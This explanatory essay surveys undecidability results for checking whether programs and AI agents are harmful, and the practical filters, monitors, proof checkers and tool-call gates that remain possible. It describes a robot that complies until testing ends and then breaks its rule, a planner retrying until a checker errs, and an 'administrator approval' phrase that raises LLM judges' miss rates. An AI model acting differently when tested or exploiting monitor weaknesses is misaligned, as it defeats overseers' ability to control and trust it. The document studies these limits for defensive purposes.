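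Checking combinations is necessary because harms can have more than one cause. If an office plan emails the payroll file to the same stranger twice, leaving out either email won't prevent the leak, but leaving out both will. Comparing the plan with doing nothing isn't enough either. Suppose a plan removes a former employee's access to the payroll file and later restores it. Doing nothing would leave the former employee with access, but leaving out only the last step would not, so the do-no-harm principle rejects the plan. A dont-disturb constraint would accept it, because the former employee already had access at the start.

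However, the do-no-harm principle allows a plan that causes harm and repairs it before the end. If the office plan gives a stranger access to the payroll file for an hour and then revokes that access, "a stranger has access" is false in the final state. To catch this, the person who writes the model has to add a fact such as "a stranger has had access", which stays true once it becomes true.

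## What filters, monitors and proofs can still guarantee (from 1996)

On a universal system, no filter can always finish checking, refuse every harmful plan and admit every harmless one. Many systems still offer firm guarantees by giving something up. Some refuse harmless plans or require a proof with each plan. Others let plans run and step in before anything forbidden happens, or limit what plans can express.

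### Plans that a filter must admit

The office administrator needs a filter that admits the plans staff need for their work, even if it doesn't admit every harmless plan. Pérez-Acle proves exactly when this is possible. The harmless plans that the filter must admit are called *obligatory*. A filter that always decides can admit every obligatory plan and no harmful one exactly when some decidable set contains all the obligatory plans and no harmful ones. If the filter may never decide on some plans, a confirmable set is enough.

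The plans that a successful filter admits form a set of the required kind, because the filter itself decides or confirms which plans belong to it. Conversely, the algorithm for any such set can serve as the filter. If the filter must admit every harmless plan, the set must contain exactly the harmless plans, and that set is neither decidable nor confirmable.

Suppose staff only need to send newsletters. The administrator can publish a plan template that sends the file "newsletter" to a list of addresses and leaves only the addresses blank. A filter can then refuse any plan that doesn't match the template. As long as "newsletter" contains no payroll data, this filter never admits a leak or blocks a plan that anyone needs.

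Letting a filter refuse some harmless plans doesn't always enable it to keep out every harmful one. A filter that must admit every harmless plan from the director, but may refuse anyone else's, will still admit some harmful plans, because the director could submit any harmless plan.

The Linux operating system uses a filter that rejects some harmless programs. Linux lets users load small programs, written in a language called eBPF, into its kernel, the part of the system that controls everything else. Before a program runs, a verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the values each register could hold. Pérez-Acle lists the verifier as an example of a decidable set that leaves out some safe programs. For instance, it may reject a program that reads entry *i* of a table if it can't establish that *i* is within the table, even if the programmer knows that it always is. The programmer can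 usually fix this by adding an explicit test of *i*, so a rejection often requires only some rewriting.

How many cases a sound filter leaves undecided depends on the rule. On Pérez-Acle's 483,641 short programs, sound methods settled 98.2% of cases when the question was whether the program performs the forbidden action, but only 42.6% of the cases with a known answer when the question was whether it keeps a secret.

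### Plans that come with a proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code*, in which a program's author attaches a proof that the program follows the recipient's safety rules. The recipient runs a simple checker that tests whether each step of the proof is valid and whether the proof is about this program. The author has to find the proof, which may be very hard. The checker always finishes, because it reads one finite proof and rejects the program if that proof fails.

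The recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so the method suits AI. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

Some harmless plans have no proof of harmlessness that the checker will accept. One such plan searches for such a proof about itself and leaks the payroll file if it finds one. Pérez-Acle's construction shows how short a plan like this can be.

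1. Take any sound checker V, and let *n* be the length of its text. Given a plan and a certificate, V always finishes, and it accepts only if the certificate proves that the plan is harmless.
2. Write a fixed set of instructions, the *wrapper*, that can run V and perform the forbidden action. Build a plan *q* from the wrapper, a quoted copy of the wrapper, and a quoted copy of V.
3. When *q* runs, it first reconstructs its own full text from the two quotations. It then runs V on that text with the first possible certificate, then the second, and so on.
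4. If V ever accepts, *q* performs the forbidden action. Since V is sound, it never accepts, and *q* is harmless.

The text of V appears only once in *q*. The wrapper appears twice, but its length doesn't depend on V, so *q* has length *n* plus a constant. Every sound rulebook of *n* bits therefore omits a harmless plan of about *n* bits.

Pérez-Acle's four test checkers fail to accept their plans for different reasons. One refuses any plan whose text contains the forbidden action, and *q* contains it. A second also refuses any plan with a loop, and *q* has one. A third accepts only plans that halt within 1,000 steps, but *q* never halts. The last accepts plans in which the forbidden action appears only in dead code. The forbidden action in *q* never runs, but the checker can't detect this because it would have to establish that the search will fail.

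A longer rulebook can cover more plans, but it has to grow at least as fast as the plans do. In Pérez-Acle's test the construction added at most 949 characters, so a sound rulebook that covered every harmless plan of up to 10,000 characters would need more than 9,000 characters, and might need far more.

The same construction works for other rules. For a confidentiality rule, *q* publishes the secret only if it finds a certificate that *q* keeps the secret. For a rule that requires an answer to every request, *q* answers every request unless it finds a certificate that *q* answers every request.

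### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs.

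The proofs cover 239 starting points for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). Testing could not establish this, because there are about 2<sup>512,000,000</sup> inputs of that size. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

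None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, because Claude needed proofs for only 239 cases, not a method for every program. If it failed on some other program, it would produce no proof rather than a wrong answer. Programmers also usually have a reason to believe their code won't crash, which a proof can make precise. The plan *q* is different because it was built only to have no proof. When a program has a bug, no valid proof exists, and trying to write one can reveal the bug. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

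The guarantee also does not rule out all harm. A library could send the payroll file to a stranger, exit normally and still satisfy the guarantee. The proofs concern a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they apply to a real computer only if the model describes it accurately.

### Limits on running time

Ethereum, a network on which people run shared programs and transfer money, limits how long each program can run. Every instruction uses *gas*. Whoever starts a program pays for the gas and sets a maximum. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee. Every run therefore ends, even though the language has unrestricted loops.

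A gas limit makes the plan-checking question decidable for a known starting point, although an exact check in advance can take about as long as the run. The limit doesn't prevent harm, because a harmful plan may be short, like the payroll leak, which takes two steps. Ethereum can undo changes because they are all entries in its own records, but the office server can't undo sending an email.

### What static analysis, monitors and rewriters can enforce

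In 2000, Fred Schneider published a theory of *execution monitors*, programs that watch another program run and step in when it is about to break a rule. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected this theory and extended it to *static analysis*, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and *program rewriting*, which changes the program beforehand so that it can't break the rule.

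| Method | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Exactly the decidable ones | A plan must not contain SEND |
| Execution monitor | Those whose violations the monitor can see coming and prevent | A program must never write to the boot sector |
| Program rewriting | All that monitors can enforce, and some others | A plan must not reveal whether a certain file exists |

The result for static analysis follows from its definition, since the method must correctly answer yes or no for every program. Hamlen and colleagues give Java's type-checker and standard virus scanners as examples. These tools enforce decidable rules about a program's text, and those rules may only approximate the ones people care about.

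Their example of a rule about behaviour protects the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. They represent it as the first 512 cells of a program's memory. By Rice's theorem, no static analysis can always tell whether a program will ever write there. A monitor only has to check the next instruction, and it can stop the program if that instruction would write to one of those cells.

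In Schneider's theory, monitors can enforce a rule if each violation shows up at a definite point in a single run and nothing the program does later can repair it. Hamlen and colleagues found that this was only an upper limit, because no monitor can enforce some of the rules that fit the description. For example, if a plan must answer every request within an hour, a monitor can detect that the hour is running out, but stopping the plan won't produce an answer. Hamlen and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce exactly those rules in Schneider's class that a rewriter can also enforce.

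Rewriters can enforce some rules that monitors can't. Suppose the office must hide the existence of a file called "merger". A plan complies if it does the same thing whether or not the file exists. A monitor can track only the run in which the file is there, so it can't compare the two cases. A rewriter can replace every instruction that lists or opens files with one that acts as if "merger" did not exist. This doesn't change what compliant plans do, and it stops all other plans from revealing whether the file exists.

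All three methods can also fail for lack of information. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish this from a lack of computing power, because a more powerful monitor might overcome that but would still lack the information. For example, if the office server can't detect that someone is photographing a screen, no monitor on the server can enforce a rule against it.

### Gates before an agent's tool calls

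Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to AI agents. A *gate* checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. The gate has to be *sound*, meaning the actions it allows never break the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it never interferes with a sequence of calls that complies.

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

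- Never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when every violation happens at some definite point and the gate can check whether the actions so far comply. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. The sequence "pay, confirm" complies, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. But the agent may then never confirm, and the gate can't reverse the payment. A system that could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but the gate has to allow or block each action immediately.

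Even when a gate can enforce a set of rules, it may be impossible to work out what the rules do. For example, someone who writes rules might want a tool that warns them if the rules can never block anything. Ray shows that whether a set of rules can ever block anything is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for 0. For any two-counter machine, we can write rules that track its current instruction and the numbers in its counters. Each time the agent performs an action called "tick", the rules carry out one instruction of the machine, but they forbid the tick that would make it halt. So the rules can block something exactly when the machine halts.

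Enforcing these rules is easy because the gate only has to evaluate one instruction at a time. But no algorithm can always determine whether the gate will ever block anything.

Ray also describes a more limited rule language in which the question is in PSPACE. Its counters can only go up, and the rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. Each recipient has a separate counter, and a rule about one recipient can't refer to another recipient's counter. Two observations make the number of cases finite.

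- **Large values are all alike.** If the limit is $500, a total above 500 can never fall back below it. An analysis therefore needs to distinguish only the values from 0 to 500 and "more than 500", or 502 cases.
- **One recipient is enough.** If some sequence of payments breaks the limit for one person, the payments to that person break it on their own. The analysis can ignore everyone else, even if the number of recipients is unlimited.

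This language can express the assistant's second and third rules. For the daily limit, a trusted clock labels each payment with the date, and each new date gets a new counter, so no counter has to go down. Allowing rules to compare two counters would make the language too powerful again, because one counter could record additions and the other subtractions, and testing whether they are equal would be the same as testing whether their difference is 0.

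The assistant's first rule is harder because it depends on whether an email contains personal information. Ray's theorem assumes the gate answers such questions correctly, but in practice the gate must rely on a fallible judge, such as a language model. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the calibration method set every judge to block everything, because it had too few examples of violations to justify a looser setting. In another test, adding a short phrase about administrator approval raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

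Ray also ran an agent through 949 tasks with a small model as the judge. The gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it.

### Checking requests instead of programs

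McCann (2026) proposes in *The Two Boundaries* that AI systems should check the effects a program requests rather than the program itself. McCann is affiliated with a company, Mashin, Inc., so may have a commercial interest in the design.

Under this proposal, a program can compute anything but has no instructions that affect the outside world. It can only produce *directives*, which are structured requests such as "send this file to this address". A single component checks every directive against a policy and either carries it out or refuses.

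In McCann's example of what can otherwise go wrong, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent gets sensitive data from the database, puts it in a web address and opens that address with the browsing tool, which the filter doesn't cover. With directives, web requests go through the same check as emails. McCann reports 454 theorems checked by the proof assistant Rocq, including proofs that no effect can bypass the check and that programs can still carry out any computation.

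McCann replies that Rice's theorem concerns the behaviour of programs, whereas a directive is a finite piece of data, so an algorithm can always determine whether the directive has the required permission. This is correct, and it is also why an execution monitor can protect the boot sector. McCann acknowledges that operating systems and databases already separate requests from their execution in this way.

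But a policy has to recognise the harmful requests. In McCann's own example, the check sees a request to open a web page with a long address, and the policy has to determine whether the address contains sensitive data in some encoded form. The office server has the same problem with the two-step leak, because a request to send "notes" to an outside address looks the same whether or not "notes" contains payroll data. The administrator could choose between these policies:

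| Refuse a request to send a file outside if | Can the server check this? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| it names the payroll file | Yes | The two-step leak succeeds |
| the plan has already read the payroll file | Yes, from a record of its actions | No leaks through SEND within one plan, but some harmless plans fail |
| the content depends on the payroll data | Not always | Would stop leaks and nothing else |

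The second policy would block a plan that counts the names in the payroll file for an internal report and then sends out the newsletter. The administrator wants the third policy, but enforcing it again depends on what the plan computes. A file may come out the same with this month's payroll data but differ with other data, and no algorithm can determine for every plan whether it would.

So McCann's design avoids Rice's theorem for any rule that can be checked from the request and the record of past actions. For other rules, whoever writes the policy has to choose between missing some violations and refusing some harmless requests. McCann concedes that the system will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

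Writing a good policy is difficult even when the rules are simple. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) of the company Corners used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for a gate. Their checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One instruction required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication.

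With the corrected rules, the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a banking test, the gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent instead sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

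### Building systems from proven parts

Another approach is to make harmful plans impossible to build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with a finite set of AI models and operations that provably have a desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems that all have the property, so nobody has to check each one.

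The operations have to preserve the property when combined, which is a stronger requirement than each being harmless alone. COPY and SEND don't meet this requirement, since each is usually harmless but together they leak the payroll file. Halting is easier to preserve, because a sequence of steps always finishes if each step does. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers therefore always halts.

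Melo and colleagues describe a simple way to guarantee acceptable outputs from a system that always halts. A *judge function* takes the input and the output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a fixed one that passes the check. For example, a model estimating the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce 1.3, and a final step can change any number above 1 to 1. The guarantee holds however badly the model performs, but the replacement outputs may not be useful.

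Loops can break this guarantee. An agent typically runs a model repeatedly, using each output to prepare the next input, and may never reach a final output for the judge to examine. Even if the judge approves every output, it hasn't checked what they do together, just as a filter that approved COPY and SEND separately would miss the leak.

Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for instance by using a counter that forces it to stop. They suggest a limit on the order of 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to reach. They also suggest about 32 possible final states, so that human experts can examine each one.

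They also argue that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable. This is true for the networks they describe, because their inputs have a fixed length and a checker could run the system on every one. It isn't true when inputs can be any length. For example, LOOP programs always halt, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one is harmless for every input.

A system that halts can be checked, but may still be unsafe. The guarantee also depends on the judge function. Melo and colleagues consider defining that function the main practical difficulty, because it has to capture human values and preferences.

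## Can harm be treated as a property of a program? (from 2014)

The proofs so far replace harm with a forbidden action specified in advance. Since 2014, several researchers have applied them to machines that might injure people, where harm is much harder to specify.

### A robot that judges someone else's software

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe four versions of the runaway-tram dilemma.

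1. The tram will hit either children or workers, depending on how you set a switch. Neither choice is right.
2. A villain is about to send the tram towards the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. In fact she is about to change her mind, but nobody can know this yet.
3. The villain pulls the lever, but the switch is too rusty to move. Shooting her would be wrong, but you don't know about the rust.
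4. The villain, who claims to have reformed, has written software to control a new switch, and she hands over its source code. A robot must release her if the software never sends a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise keep her in custody.

In the fourth case there is one right choice, and the robot has all the information that determines it. But the robot must answer a plan-checking question in which the forbidden action is putting a switch in a dangerous setting, so no algorithm can always make the right choice.

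Englert and colleagues then make the robot's task look easier by having the engineer promise that, for some known constant *c*, her software takes at most *cn* + *c* steps on any input of length *n*. This rules out endless loops, but the question is still undecidable, for the same reason as with LOOP programs. On an input of length *n*, the switch software can simulate some other program for *n* steps and send a train onto the closed track if that program halts within those steps.

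The robot can eventually identify dangerous software by trying every input in turn. But if the software is safe, this search never ends and an innocent engineer stays in custody. Refusing a harmless office plan has minor consequences by comparison.

Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. They also oppose any development of autonomous weapons, and worry that a government could cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem shows only that every such robot fails on some software, not that any particular mistake was unavoidable.

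### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, asked whether people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of the paper in January 2021. It defines two functions:

- **Harm(*R*, *D*)** returns "true" if running program *R* on input *D* will harm humans, and "false" otherwise. *D* describes the state of the world.
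- **Control(*R*, *D*)** lets *R* run on *D* if Harm returns "false", and blocks it otherwise.

The *harming problem* is to compute the first function. No algorithm can do this for every program, because a program can simulate a Turing machine and then carry out an instruction called HarmHumans() if the simulation halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can contain anything a universal machine could run, and that its language includes HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

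This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Under their definition, a machine is containable only if some control strategy is both sound (it stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm) and complete (it lets the machine act the rest of the time). Locking the machine in a sealed box would be sound, but they object that people would then lose its benefits.

A control can also stop harm while a program runs, without predicting it. If all harm came from the instruction HarmHumans(), a monitor could let the program run and block that one instruction, just as one can protect a disk's boot sector. Real harm has no such label, so the monitor would need another way to recognise it.

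The theorem also covers all programs, so it doesn't by itself establish the conclusion about a superintelligent machine, which runs one particular program. Being able to simulate any Turing machine doesn't make that program's harmfulness undecidable. Some inputs must also lead it to simulate a machine and then harm people if the simulation halts. The office server can simulate any Turing machine, but no input can make it leak payroll data if SEND works only for addresses inside the office and nothing else moves data out.

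Alfonseca and colleagues used tiny Turing machines to illustrate how hard prediction is. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines never halted but had not proved it. The 2025 paper on the fifth Busy Beaver value has since settled the question for all five-state machines, but the halting problem remains undecidable for Turing machines in general.

### Robots that never finish

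Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, call Englert and colleagues' example "somewhat special", because the robot's ethics depend on its ability to analyse another agent's program. They wanted a result for any rule of law or ethics that a robot might have to follow.

Rice's theorem does not directly prove that harm by a robot is undecidable. The theorem concerns programs that receive one input and may run forever without producing an output. A robot receives inputs endlessly and must respond to each in a finite time, which makes some questions about its behaviour decidable. For example, if its sensors can send only finitely many different signals, a checker can determine whether the robot always stays still for its first ten responses by trying every possible sequence of ten inputs.

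In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a version of the theorem for robots. Each robot repeats a cycle of reading its sensors, computing and acting, with a fixed limit on the number of instructions per cycle. A robot's behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of inputs and responses it could produce, and the robot follows a rule if every sequence in that set does.

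Their theorem covers rules that meet two conditions, which they call *regular*:

- If a sequence breaks the rule, it still breaks the rule when a period of idling comes first.
- If idling forever breaks the rule, it still does so after a period of activity.

"Stay still for the first ten responses" fails the first condition, because ten idle responses at the start would turn any violation into compliance.

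No algorithm can decide which robots follow a given regular rule, for any such rule that some robots follow and others break. The proof uses a robot that simulates a Turing machine M in the background, a few steps per cycle. How the robot acts depends on whether the rule allows idling forever.

| Does idling forever follow the rule? | While M is running | If M halts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The robot idles | It starts to behave like some robot that breaks the rule |
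| No | The robot behaves like some robot that follows the rule | It idles forever |

In both cases, the robot follows the rule exactly when M never halts. Compliance is therefore not even confirmable.

A second theorem concerns testers who read the robot's program, try it out and then give a verdict. A robot that can find out the verdict can follow the rule until the test ends, then break the rule only if it passed. This defeats any deterministic tester, even one that could do things no algorithm can. The proof doesn't cover a tester who keeps the verdict secret, although a robot might infer from being put to work that it had passed.

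Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go too far when they also claim to have ruled out *ethical governors*, which are supposed to stop a robot from acting unethically as it runs. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, describes a governor that receives the record of everything the robot has perceived and done, along with its next proposed action. If the action would break the rules, the governor replaces it with an acceptable one, and it never has to predict what the robot will do later. Such a governor is possible if an algorithm can check any record against the rules and at least one acceptable action is always available.

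### When harm depends on how a program works

Alfonseca and colleagues also cited Rice's theorem, which they described as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, such as "harm humans". Their description omits the condition that the property must be behavioural, meaning that it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that being contained or moral may not meet this condition, because it can also depend on how a program computes its outputs.

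Suppose two machines always give the same outputs, but one of them also writes a secret on its tape and then erases it. Anyone watching the tape can read the secret, so only the machine that never writes it is contained. Fox's example for morality is a self-driving bus carrying twenty children, which has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. If its program takes an hour to make the right choice, the bus will go off the cliff. Since extra loops can slow down any program without changing its outputs, a requirement that includes a time limit can't depend on outputs alone.

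Fox accepts that Rice's theorem applies if a harmless program is defined as one that never outputs anything harmful, which is how Fox reads Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. For broader definitions, Fox concludes that the question is still open.

The reduction used to prove Rice's theorem still works for both examples, though Fox is right that the theorem by itself doesn't settle them. For containment, take a program that simulates M and writes the secret on its tape if M halts. If the simulation itself reveals nothing, the program is contained exactly when M never halts. For time limits, Englert and colleagues' switch software always responds quickly, but it makes a fatal choice on some input exactly when the simulated program halts.

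Their proof needs inputs of unlimited length and a time limit that grows with the input. If the bus's sensors send a fixed number of bits and the program must respond within a second, a checker could in principle try every input. So a strict time limit can make the question decidable, but only if the number of cases is also finite.

### The same program in different circumstances

Two factories run identical programs on identical robot arms, which have no sensors that can detect a person. Both programs receive the same inputs and send the same signals to their motors, but one arm swings through empty space and the other hits someone. Harm therefore can't be a property of the program alone, or even of its outputs.

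Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by giving Harm a second input, the state of the world. That input has to include everything relevant, such as where people are standing, and the definition of harm has to account for what the arm's movements do to them. Jilk instead judges each action by the history of perceptions and actions before it, so the same action can be acceptable after one history and unacceptable after another. But the two arms have identical histories, so no rule of this kind can tell them apart. Jilk distinguishes an agent's intentions, actions and outcomes, and argues that attempts to validate outcomes in the physical world are futile.

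Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence. Calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. A tiny change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system qualifies.

Before a theorem about programs can say anything about harm, someone has to specify:

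- the environment, including how it starts, what inputs it can provide and what each output causes
- the observer, including whether they can see the program's memory or measure how long it takes
- the harmful events, described precisely enough for someone to recognise them in a record of what happened

A program is then harmful if one of those events can occur when it runs in that environment. This is a property of what the observer can see, so the earlier proofs apply if the programs are universal.

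Harm is no easier to check just because people may never agree on a full list of harmful events. The undecidability proof needs only one act that everyone considers harmful in the chosen environment, and agreement that silent computation is harmless. Any fuller definition of harm that includes that act and allows silent computation is undecidable too. An incomplete list is a bigger problem for proving that a program is harmless, because such a proof covers only the listed events. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in those theorems is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

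Some actions are hard to put on the list because their harm depends on another program. Jilk considers an agent that builds a successor. If the rules forbid building any successor that would break them, no algorithm or governor can apply the rules to every case. Requiring every successor to run under the same governor may avoid this problem, but it limits the kinds of successor the agent can build. It may also be undecidable whether an agent's actions install the governor.

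### Forbidden acts, leaked secrets and failures to help

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids robots to hurt people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. A failure to help is the absence of an event, so it has a different logical form from a forbidden act. A leak has a third form, because finding one means comparing what a program does under two values of a secret.

| Rule | Following it means | Breaking it means |
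|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | At every step, the action does not occur | At some step, the action occurs |
| Keep a secret bit hidden | Every item in the report for one value also appears, in the same position, in the report for the other | Some item in one report never appears in that position in the other |
| Answer every request | Every request gets an answer at some step | Some request gets no answer at any step |

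A search can confirm that something happens at some step, but it can't confirm that something holds for every step or request, or never happens, because it can't check infinitely many cases. Of the six entries, only "at some step, the action occurs" involves neither an "every" nor a "never".

This explains why a simple search fails, and Pérez-Acle shows that a cleverer procedure would fail too. No procedure can confirm every leak or every failure to answer, as the section on Rice's theorem showed. Two more plans, which also simulate a Turing machine M on a fixed input, show that no procedure can confirm every case of compliance either.

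| Plan | If M never halts | If M halts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate M, then publish the secret bit | Keeps the secret, because both reports stay empty | Leaks it |
| For request number *n*, simulate M for *n* steps; loop forever if M halts within them, and otherwise answer | Answers every request | Fails to answer all requests from some number onward |

Each plan complies exactly when M never halts, so a procedure that confirmed either kind of compliance for all plans would also confirm non-halting, which no procedure can do for every machine. Neither compliance nor violation is therefore confirmable for secrets or for requests.

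The result for leaks depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees what a plan publishes but not when. The proof that leaks are not confirmable uses a plan that publishes 0 at once if the secret bit is 0, but simulates M first if it is 1. An observer with a clock could tell the two cases apart by the delay, so that plan would leak whether or not M halts. Leaks would then be confirmable, though compliance still would not be. To confirm a leak, a checker could run the plan with both values of the bit, side by side, and look for the first step at which the published reports differ.

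Similarly, a deadline makes it possible to confirm some failures to help. Suppose a hospital monitor must call a nurse within a minute of any alarm. A log can show that the monitor missed this deadline, but if the monitor only had to call a nurse eventually, the call might still be coming. Even with a deadline, though, no finite log can establish that the monitor will never miss one, however many years it runs.

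Refusing a plan whenever a filter is unsure is safe only where doing nothing is harmless. Refusal prevents the plan from performing a forbidden action or leaking a secret, but if the plan was supposed to call a nurse, refusal may leave a patient without help. Englert and colleagues' robot has the same difficulty, because keeping the engineer in custody wrongs her if her software is safe.

### Do developers face arbitrary programs?

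A common reply to these theorems is that developers never have to judge arbitrary programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, argues that the proof doesn't rule out practical work on making future AI systems safe. A forum post, *design implement and verify*, gives the example of a calculator, whose designer needs one program that adds numbers and doesn't have to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't. Programmers also develop an understanding of why their software works as they write it. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that "we would be toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that someone had simply handed us, but that fortunately this is not the task.

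This is a good reply to Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion about containment, since a developer can choose a system that can be verified. Jilk agrees that people can still prove things about a particular agent. It is easy to prove that an agent that never acts will never break a prohibition. For a useful agent, the work could be enormous, because developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code. If the agent learned from experience, the proof would have to cover every possible history of inputs.

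Fox doubts that developers understand their systems as well as the reply assumes. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, and Fox suggests that future ones may be so opaque that they "may as well have descended from outer space". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. So for a network of fixed size, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check it, not undecidability. The paper accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, and argues only that a general procedure for certifying AI systems is unlikely.

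The same paper cites Alfonseca and colleagues as having shown that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable while a system is running. This is true if the question covers everything the action might eventually lead to, but not if a monitor only has to recognise an event on a fixed list before it happens.

The reply about arbitrary programs is weakest when whoever checks the program didn't choose it. The robot in the fourth dilemma has to judge whatever software the engineer gives it, and the office administrator has to judge whatever plans people submit. Similarly, a company may choose its AI system carefully and still not know what plans the system will write.

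Englert and colleagues warn that it isn't clear what it would mean for difficult programs to be too rare to matter, because the proportion of hard cases depends heavily on how programs are encoded. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical", since tests caught nearly all the harmful programs in a random sample but failed on programs designed to defeat them. An attacker who knows how a checker works can write such a program.

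A capable planner could have the same effect without hostile intent. Suppose it earns credit for finishing tasks and submits a different plan whenever a checker rejects one. If the checker wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, a planner that submits 10,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

A sound filter refuses every harmful plan, whether an attacker or a planner wrote it. But this guarantee covers only the harmful events on the filter's list. If the office server gains a PRINT action and nobody updates the list, a filter that is sound for leaks through SEND could admit a plan that prints the payroll file in the lobby.

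## AI agents with a short list of tools (from 2023)

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Its tools are its primitives, and its plan is the sequence of tool calls it makes. A language model continues text by adding one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*.

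Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model on its own is a finite machine. Only finitely many texts fit in the context window, so a large enough lookup table could replace a model that always gives the same output for the same text. An agent can do more because it can store results outside the window and call the model again.

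### Adding a memory

Schuurmans connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a dictionary, a memory that stores values under names and has no limit on its size. The system repeats four steps:

1. Fetch the current prompt from the dictionary and fill in any stored values it refers to.
2. Send the prompt to the model.
3. Search the reply for instructions such as "i+=1" and update the dictionary.
4. Stop if the next prompt is "halt". Otherwise start again.

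The prompts make this system simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the scanned symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The prompt for A includes the scanned symbol and describes both outcomes, and the model has to reply with the right one.

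Schuurmans tested all 29 possible cases with the model's randomness turned off, and every reply was correct. This proves the system is universal, because a simulation of any length only repeats these cases. The program around the model just matches simple text patterns.

Some other models failed to get the 29 replies right. Schuurmans could not get reliable results from prompts that used "if, then, else", so the final prompts use only "if, then".

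### Using the model's output as memory

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did not use the dictionary. Their model reads the first two symbols of a long string and adds its output to the end, and the system then moves on by one symbol. If the output is always a copy of the first symbol, ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB. The whole string passes through a two-symbol window, like a tape joined into a loop. Hao Wang studied such systems, called *Lag systems*, in 1963 and proved that they can be universal.

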